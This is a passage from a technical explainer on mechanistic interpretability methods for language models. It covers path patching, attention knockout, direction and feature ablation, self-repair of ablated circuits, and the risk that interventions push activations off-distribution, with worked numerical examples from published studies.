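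For attention heads, researchers can be more precise, because a head uses its input in three ways: for its queries, for its keys and for its values, which determine what it copies. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads influence the name movers' queries. For each candidate, which they called the sender, they used a procedure called *path patching*, with four runs of the model:

1. Run the IOI prompt and store all the activations.
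2. Run a matching prompt with three unrelated names and store all the activations.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output from step 2, holding every other head at its value from step 1. Record the queries that the name movers would compute from this input.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, replacing only the name movers' queries with the recorded ones.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 stops the change from reaching the name movers through a third head. The change can still pass through MLP blocks, so a "direct" connection here means one with no other head in between. In the last run, the sender writes its normal output and the name movers process their altered queries as usual, so both ends of the connection still work.

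The four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) lowered the logit difference substantially through this route. When Wang and colleagues cut all four connections together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

### Cutting a longer route

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add to a residual stream:

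output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The first layer affects the output both directly and through the second. To separate these routes, the researchers duplicate the shared parts until every route has its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies are the same, this is the original network. To cut a route, they give its copy a counterfactual input. For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples its input, the normal input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0:

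| Route cut | Copies set to 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12 |
| From f₀ through f₁ | x₃ | 3 × (0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| From f₀ directly to the output | x₁ | 3 × (2 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 10 |
| Both, as if ablating f₀ | x₃ and x₁ | 3 × (0 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 4 |

Ablating f₀ lowers the output by 8, and path patching shows that 6 of this comes from its effect on f₁.

The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, routes across the 12 layers, before counting token positions. Researchers therefore test hypotheses about groups of routes instead of trying each one.

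Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an explanation of induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. In this explanation, a head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. They cut every route into the two induction heads except those the explanation required. They then measured how much the loss changed at each token of ordinary web text, on a scale where 100% means no change and 0% means as much change as cutting off the induction heads entirely.

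The simple explanation scored only 28.2%. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, some of which carry information about several recent tokens, raised the score to 55.2%. Many of the remaining errors were on words that had already appeared in the text, such as a second "Newport". One of the two heads, 1.5, also seemed to make earlier words more likely to recur even when the preceding words did not match, which the researchers call *parroting*. Adding the routes needed for parroting raised the score to 73.5%. Ablating the whole head would not have separated the effects of its two functions.

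Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caution that a high score shows only that the remaining routes are sufficient, since other routes may do the same job.

### Blocking attention between two tokens

Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions, so a researcher can cut the link between two tokens by changing the attention weights. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this *attention knockout*. A head computes its weights from a score for each pair of tokens:

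weights = softmax(scores + M)

The attention mask M is added to the scores and is normally 0 for every token the head may attend to. Setting a token's entry to −∞ blocks it by making its attention weight exactly 0. If the scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the first token changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The weights must still sum to 1, so the head copies more from the other two tokens. Other positions can still read the blocked token, and the head can still read other positions.

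Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts per model that the model had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", for which the answer is "Apple". They blocked all heads at the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first, then about the subject.

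Information about the subject can still reach the last position when a knockout blocks direct attention between them. An earlier layer may already have moved that information to the position of "owned", which the last position can still attend to. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the last position lacks information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues used a coarser cut to find out where the model adds knowledge about the subject. At the subject's last token, they zeroed the output of either the attention layers or the MLP blocks for ten consecutive layers. They then multiplied the residual stream there by the model's final matrix and checked how many of the 50 top-scoring tokens were related to the subject. The early MLP blocks were the main source of this knowledge. This may not hold for other models, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way* (2025)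 used a similar knockout and found that early attention layers contributed more than MLP blocks in models based on Qwen.

### Twelve cuts against toxic text

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) cut connections in GPT-2 small to make it produce less toxic text. Most circuit searches look for connections that are sufficient for a behaviour, but this one looked for a small set whose removal would break it.

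They first rewrote the model as a graph with 158 nodes: the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and the output. These form 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer do not feed into each other, which rules out 792 pairs and leaves 11,611 connections. Li and Janson's count of 32,491 for the same model is higher because it treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

Trying every combination of cuts would be impossible, so the researchers learned a mask by gradient descent. Each connection from A to B has a weight w between 0 and 1, and B receives

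w × v + (1 − w) × μ

where v is A's normal output and μ is the replacement, either zero or A's mean output. A weight of 1 leaves the connection intact and a weight of 0 cuts it. All the weights start at 1, and training adjusts them to minimise

L(ordinary text) − α × L(toxic text) + λ(t) × (penalty for cuts)

L is the average loss. The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, and the second rewards it for predicting toxic text badly. The third is a penalty that limits the number of cuts. Its coefficient, λ(t) = (t − 20)/10,000, grows during training, so the search can first find cuts that work and then drop the unnecessary ones. The paper gives the penalty as the sum of all the weights w, but that would encourage cuts, so the intended penalty is presumably the sum of 1 − w. After training, the researchers rounded every weight to 0 or 1. They did not change GPT-2's own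 parameters at any point.

The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The toxic text was posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that an automatic classifier rated above 0.9 for toxicity. The search cut 12 connections with zeros as the replacement and α = 0.2, and 84 with means and α = 0.15.

For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the first two terms of the same loss. They also tried task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a model towards toxic text and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. A different classifier scored the models' output from 0 to 1:

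| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 | 4.954 |
| 12 cuts | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 | 5.027 |
| 84 cuts | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 | 4.895 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 | 11.817 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 | 5.357 |

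Cutting about 0.1% of the connections lowered toxicity on the worst prompts from 0.944 to 0.567 and raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 1.6%. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxicity, but it raised perplexity on ordinary text that followed toxic text to about 16 times the original model's.

With 84 cuts, toxicity fell further, and the loss on ordinary text dropped below the original model's, perhaps because the search had optimised for this kind of text. The search was also supposed to raise the loss on toxic text, but 12 cuts raised it by only 0.07, and 84 cuts lowered it slightly. The edited models wrote less toxic text but could still predict it about as well as before, so they had evidently kept most of what they had learned about it.

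Part of the drop on the worst prompts may come from selecting only prompts for which the original model's output scored above 0.9, since almost any change to a model could lower such extreme scores. The drop from 0.453 to 0.328 across all toxic prompts avoids this problem. A comparison with 12 random cuts would have shown how much of that drop depended on these particular connections.

### One feature, many neurons

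A neuron is a smaller target than a connection, but ablating a neuron can still have unrelated effects, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A model can also spread one feature over many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the residual stream along the same direction, so later layers read a total of 10. Ablating one neuron lowers the total to 9.9, and a researcher might conclude that the feature does not matter. Deleting the direction from the sum removes the whole signal, and the researcher does not need to find the 100 neurons.

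This deletion is the projection used in amnesic probing:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

where w has length 1. For example, let h = (4, 2) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · w = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, and

h′ = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new vector has no component along w, because 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. Its component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is still 2. Zeroing the first coordinate instead would give (0, 2). That would leave part of the target in place, a component of 1.6 along w, and would damage the perpendicular component by changing it from 2 to −1.2.

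The projection sets the signal along w to zero, which may be as unnatural as zeroing a head. A researcher can instead set the signal to its average value m by subtracting (h · w − m) w from h. Either edit applies only where the researcher makes it, so later layers can write to the same direction again.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared removing single units with removing directions in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. Part of each MLP block in this model consists of units that compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words. Ablating its output changed the loss by less than 0.001, but deleting the direction for this distinction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as deleting a random direction.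 For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that researchers studying a redundant network should ablate directions, because ablating single units will make features look less important than they are.

The ratios probably exaggerate how special these directions are. A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions usually carries little of the activity, so deleting it does little harm. A direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along these would be a stricter control. The comparison with the single unit does not depend on the choice of control direction.

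### Cutting features

Projection also affects any feature whose direction is not perpendicular to w. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to avoid this by splitting an activation into separate terms:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε is what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. To ablate feature 1, a researcher subtracts f₁v₁ and keeps everything else, including ε.

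Suppose the vector (4, 2) from the example above is the sum of two features, each with an activation of 2.5, along (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Subtracting the first feature leaves (2.5, 0), which is the second feature. Projection leaves (1.6, −1.2) because it also deletes the part of the second feature that lies along w. Subtracting a feature is more precise, but only if the autoencoder has split the vector correctly.

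Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, searched for circuits made of such features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their autoencoders had 64 features for every dimension of the activation, far too many to ablate one at a time. They therefore started from a method called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an ablation as

effect ≈ gradient × (replacement − normal activation)

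The gradient is the rate at which the measured output changes with the activation. If the gradient is 0.5 and the ablation would lower the activation from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. Estimating effects this way takes two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation for the whole network, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a version that ranks connections. The estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two activations.

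In tests on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents", fewer than 100 nodes, counting both features and error terms, accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Ablating a few of these nodes destroyed the behaviour, while destroying it by ablating neurons took hundreds of them. But the error terms made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Some of the computation therefore depends on information that the features don't capture.

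Readable features also let a person decide what to cut. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

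| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

A gender accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier's answers revealed nothing about gender. The researchers could not interpret the neurons, so they used the balanced data to choose which ones to ablate. Even with this advantage, ablating neurons worked much worse.

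### Are neurons a worse target than features?

The comparison depends on what counts as a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier circuit studies used the coordinates of an MLP block's *output* as their neurons. Each coordinate mixes all the neurons inside the block, because the block multiplies their activations by a matrix before writing to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations from before this multiplication. Huang found an error in code for ablating heads that also came from zeroing on the wrong side of such a matrix.

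On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect, which needs only one gradient calculation, closed the remaining gap with features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on two tests. The model still chose the right verb form when all the other neurons were held at their means, and it lost almost all of its preference for that form when only those 200 were held at their means. The attention heads continued to run in both tests, so the 200 neurons don't fully explain how the model does the task.

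Neurons are already part of the model, so using them leaves no reconstruction error and requires no autoencoder, but their meanings still need to be interpreted. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues traced a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

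They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 such questions. Scaling only this neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron can therefore be a good target for some steps of a computation, even though Oskin's single units had almost no effect.

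## Why does behaviour often survive the removal of its circuit?

An ablation can target the right component and still barely change the output. In GPT-2 small, three name mover heads write the answer to the IOI prompts. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of all three to zero, and the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The behaviour partly survives because other units offset the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

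### What replaces the name movers

To find out where the missing signal came from, Gong and colleagues added up what each group of heads wrote directly into the logit difference before and after the ablation:

| Heads | Normal run | Name movers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident, when they ablated the name movers to check for copies they had missed. They searched again for heads that write to the logits and named the eight strongest "backup name movers". In a normal run, four of these behave much like weak name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mostly copy the wrong name.

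The backup heads restored 1.11 of the missing 2.52, and the other 133 heads restored 1.17, so the known backups account for only about half of the repair by attention heads. The 133 include the two negative name movers, which normally make the right name less likely but do so less strongly once the name movers are gone.

This redundancy also means that the effects of ablating heads one at a time don't add up to the effect of ablating them together. Zeroing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and zeroing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Zeroing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 sum of their separate effects. Even then, about half of the logit difference remains.

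Wang and colleagues proposed a test for whether a circuit includes its backups. They ablate some of the circuit's heads twice, once in the full model and once with everything outside the circuit already ablated. If the circuit is complete, the two results should be similar. Their circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or by class. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. The full model evidently had further ways to do the task.

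### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small and on tasks other than copying names. McGrath and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating it. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts.

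"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes two ways that later layers compensate for an ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablation was in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP blocks accounted for more of this recovery when the ablation was deeper in the network, and for almost all of it when the ablation was at layer 23 of 32.

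Two tiny models from the same paper show why these responses are hard to tell apart. In both, an early unit adds 5 to the output and a later unit reacts to it:

| | Early unit | Later unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, normal run | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Erasure, early unit ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, normal run | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Backup, early unit ablated | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In both models, the early unit has a direct effect of 5 and a total effect of 0. In the first model, the later unit was already cancelling the early unit's signal, and it stops when that signal is removed. In the second, the later unit was inactive and starts compensating when the early unit is removed.

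It is unclear why a model would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model also withstands ablation and was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can do without it. Models can also withstand damaged inputs without having been trained on them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small attention-only model on clean number sequences, and it could often continue corrupted ones even with all the heads of one layer ablated.

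### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text. They ablated single heads in several families of models by resampling from unrelated text, and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The amount varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

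Some of the repair happened even when no later head or MLP block could respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the length of the stream's vector. A head that supports the right answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

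change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not only the head's share.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale changed in this direction on 91% of the tested tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they recommend treating it only as a rough sign that the mechanism matters.

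Another part of the repair comes from individual neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, their combined effect is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons often account for much of this cancellation. The last MLP block in Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in more than 40% of the cases studied, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. Which neurons respond depends on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens.

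### Finding backups by removing the main heads

Ranking heads by their ablation effect misses a backup, because ablating it does little while the main heads are working. The method that Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation therefore tests every candidate unit u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a main set S that the researcher has already identified:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u when S is gone) − E(effect of ablating u when S is present)

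E measures how much the model's logits change. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the model normally gives it, averaged over prompts. If every logit rises by 1, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities stay the same. The score is high for a unit that matters much more once S is removed, and zero for a unit that matters equally with and without S.

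A small example proves that measurements on the intact model can be insufficient. Let the output be

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 when the main set is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the activation of a backup. Another unit, n, is irrelevant and does not appear in the formula. Both b and n are normally 1.

| Main set | Neither unit ablated | b ablated | n ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
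| Present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, and ablating either one leaves the output unchanged. The gradient of the output with respect to both is also zero, because b is multiplied by 1 − q = 0. Any score that uses only activation, ablation effect and gradient therefore gives b and n the same value. Once the main set is ablated, ablating b removes the entire output, while ablating n still does nothing.

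The difference between a unit's two effects is also the sum of all its interactions with the main set. With three name movers, a candidate could interact with any one of them, any pair or all three together, which makes seven possible interactions. Measuring the candidate with all three removed avoids a separate experiment for each.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the score finds the eight known backups among the 141 heads that are not name movers. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5:

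| Ranking method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because some heads are important in both conditions. Even with it, the top of the ranking was imperfect. The first eight heads included four of the known backups, and the first twenty included six.

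Removing any three heads might expose the same backups by damaging the model. To rule this out, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these as the main set, the result fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Holding normalisation at its normal scale raised the result from 0.941 to 0.983, so normalisation was not responsible either.

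Real backup heads are less hidden than the backup in the proof. They already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in a normal run, and the proof covers only scores that treat each unit separately. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives 0.93 in the intact model. Ranking them by their attention from the last token to the right name gives 0.96, but requires knowing what a name mover does.

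Finding the labelled heads doesn't establish that they produce the repair, so the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads. But holding the eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based score in the intact model caused a fall of 1.36, and none of them was a known backup. A large fall therefore shows that the model depends on these heads' responses, but it can't be used to identify which heads are the backups.

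The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The score was positively correlated with how much repair each head carried in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of attention head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, ablating the four main induction heads together with the ten highest-scoring heads hurt the copying of repeated sequences 1.9 to 22 times as much as ablating the same four with ten random heads. However, the best gradient-based score in the intact model did about as well, with an average ratio of 6.9 compared with 6.7. So far, testing heads after removing the main set has shown a large advantage only for the IOI backups.

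### The case that nothing switches on

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later units already respond to the ablated component in every normal run, some by counteracting it, and that ablation only stops this counteraction. On this view, self-repair is not a reaction to damage. An ordinary ablation can't test the idea because it compares only two points, with the signal and without it. A backup that switches on when the signal is removed could look the same at both points as a unit that responds in proportion to the signal.

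They therefore varied the signal gradually. In their true-or-false task, they set the core neurons to a series of doses λ, where +1 is the normal value and −1 is the value from the matching statement of the opposite class. At each dose, they measured how much a later unit r contributed to the correct answer, by swapping in its activation from the matching statement at the same dose. Between +1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

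E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

The constant own_r is what the unit contributes from information that does not come through the core neurons, and the slope γ_r describes how the unit responds to those neurons. The paper calls the unit a *counterweight* if γ_r is negative, because it contributes more as the core signal weakens, and a *relay* if γ_r is positive, because it passes the signal on.

For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted line for its effect on the model's preference for the right answer on true statements is −0.33 − 0.73λ, where λ is the dose. The neuron lowers that preference by 1.06 in a normal run (λ = 1) and by only 0.33 at a dose of 0, and it raises it by 0.40 at a dose of −1. The slope is the same throughout, but someone who compared only the normal run with the dose of −1 would see the effect change from negative to positive, which looks like a repair mechanism starting up.

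The researchers used the weights to select units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong". Of the 81 units, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. The more closely a unit's input weights lined up with the direction in which the core neurons write, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the coupling exists before any ablation, though the alignment does not distinguish counterweights from relays.

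To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1 and measured the contribution at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the new contributions considerably better, so the response is slightly bent. The new doses also lay between the old ones, and when the researchers instead predicted the contribution at either end dose from the other four, the typical error was about 17% of the unit's range. These tests are good evidence that the response is smooth, but they do not show that it is linear.

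In this study, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate, because swapping one natural value for another doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas deleting a head's output usually does.

These results all come from one true-or-false task. To test whether the law holds elsewhere, the researchers varied the signal from two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to 10.7, a negative name mover that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13.

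Two of the other three heads, both known backups, barely responded. The third, 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it received the signal largely through 10.7. Controlling 10.7 along with the name movers made 11.10's response nearly straight.

### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts agree on more than their language suggests. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps, and they measured how much the logit difference fell when they ablated a backup head at each step:

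| Name movers weakened by | Average fall from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

Each step adds 0.014 or 0.015, an almost exactly linear increase with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on. The backups have some effect even at full strength, so "dormant" is too strong a word for the average one.

The term "counterweight" can also mislead, because a unit with a negative slope does not necessarily work against the right answer. If own_r is 0.15 and γ_r is −0.05, the unit contributes +0.10 in a normal run and +0.15 at a dose of 0, so it helps in both cases but helps more when the signal is gone. The backup heads as a group seem to behave this way, since they contribute +0.57 in a normal run. The late MLP neurons that cancel an earlier head, however, do lower the logit.

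Conditional co-ablation treats these two kinds of response differently. It is designed to find units that gain importance after an ablation, so it ranks a unit that merely stops opposing the answer near the bottom. For example, if a neuron contributes −0.7 in a normal run and 0 after the ablation, its own ablation effect shrinks and it gets a negative score, even though it accounts for part of the repair. A full account of self-repair on a task would need to include both kinds of response.

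Researchers disagree about whether some units respond only once the main component has failed. Rushing and Nanda describe how that could work. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head that can do so copies the name and writes a second signal that it has been copied, which keeps later heads inactive. If that head is missing, the first signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support of this, they found that backup heads begin to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But they note that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have such backups.

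The two studies come closest to direct conflict over head 10.6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from +0.07 to +0.21 without the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found its response essentially flat, with a slope of −0.012 and a standard error of 0.007. Differences between the experiments could explain this. One study removed three name movers, used zeros, and measured only what the head writes directly to the logits. The other altered two, used values from matched prompts, and also included the head's effects through later units. It is also possible that 10.6 responds only when all three name movers have failed, which would make it a true switch.

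Averages can't settle the question, because if a head switches on abruptly but at a different dose for each prompt, its average response over many prompts will still rise smoothly. A decisive experiment would follow each head on each prompt separately. It would lower the signal of all three name movers together in many small steps, with normalisation held fixed, and record both the direct and the total effect of every later head. The researchers would fit each head's slope using only doses close to the normal run, then predict its response to full removal. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the predictions should be roughly correct. A switch would show up as a head whose response stays flat at first and rises later. Ahmad and colleagues write that such a unit would be "genuine gating" and that their results do not rule it out.

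### What a small ablation effect means

A small ablation effect may mean that the model doesn't use the component, that other units made up for its loss, or that later units largely cancel its contribution even when nothing is ablated.

Comparing a component's total effect with its direct effect helps to separate these cases. The name movers have a direct effect of 2.52 but a total effect of 0.28, and a gap that large is a clear sign of compensation. The comparison works only for components that write directly to the logits. The S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, so a researcher would have to measure that change in attention instead.

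If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the next step is to hold later units at their normal outputs, a few at a time, to find which ones the repair depends on. It is easiest to start with normalisation, because it is a single number and requires no search. Another check is to ablate the component together with a suspected backup. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, as with the eleven IOI heads, each compensates for the loss of the other.

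Self-repair is a particular problem for automatic searches that remove one component after another and keep those with a large effect. McGrath and colleagues point out that after the first few removals, the search is measuring a network that has already adjusted. Rushing and Nanda are less worried, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still be detectable. The IOI circuit is a reason not to rely on this, since removing all three of the heads most important to its final step reduced the logit difference by only a tenth.

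When an ablation has little effect, someone trying to stop the behaviour can conclude that the ablation failed, but someone trying to explain how the model normally produces the behaviour can't conclude that the ablated heads play no part in it. The model may have used a different set of heads during the ablated run.

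## Can an intervention give the expected result through the wrong mechanism?

Self-repair can hide the effect of an intervention on the right component. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even though the model never works that way on its own. The argument has three premises:

1. An edit can put the model in an off-distribution state, one that no natural input produces.
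2. Later units can respond to that state in ways they never do on natural inputs.
3. The output can still match the researcher's prediction.

A correct prediction doesn't necessarily show that the model normally uses the edited activation as the researcher supposed. Most of the evidence comes from patching experiments, in which the researcher copies all or part of an activation from one prompt's run into another's and predicts how the answer will change.

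### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove the first premise for a simple case. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes contains two points that can be combined this way to give a point outside the shape.

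They then tested three common methods on Llama-based models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, and another replaces an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find directions along which patching changes the model's answer as intended. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was.

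Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. A layer that uses only the sum of two coordinates responds identically to (3, 1) and (100, −96), even if the model never produces the second pair. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, its size doesn't matter.

Grant and colleagues call a departure *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it causes changes in behaviour that the experiment doesn't reveal. In one of their examples, three units read an activation, and the model chooses class A if their outputs add up to more than zero. The researcher takes activations from class B and adds the average difference between the classes:

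| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, example 1, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
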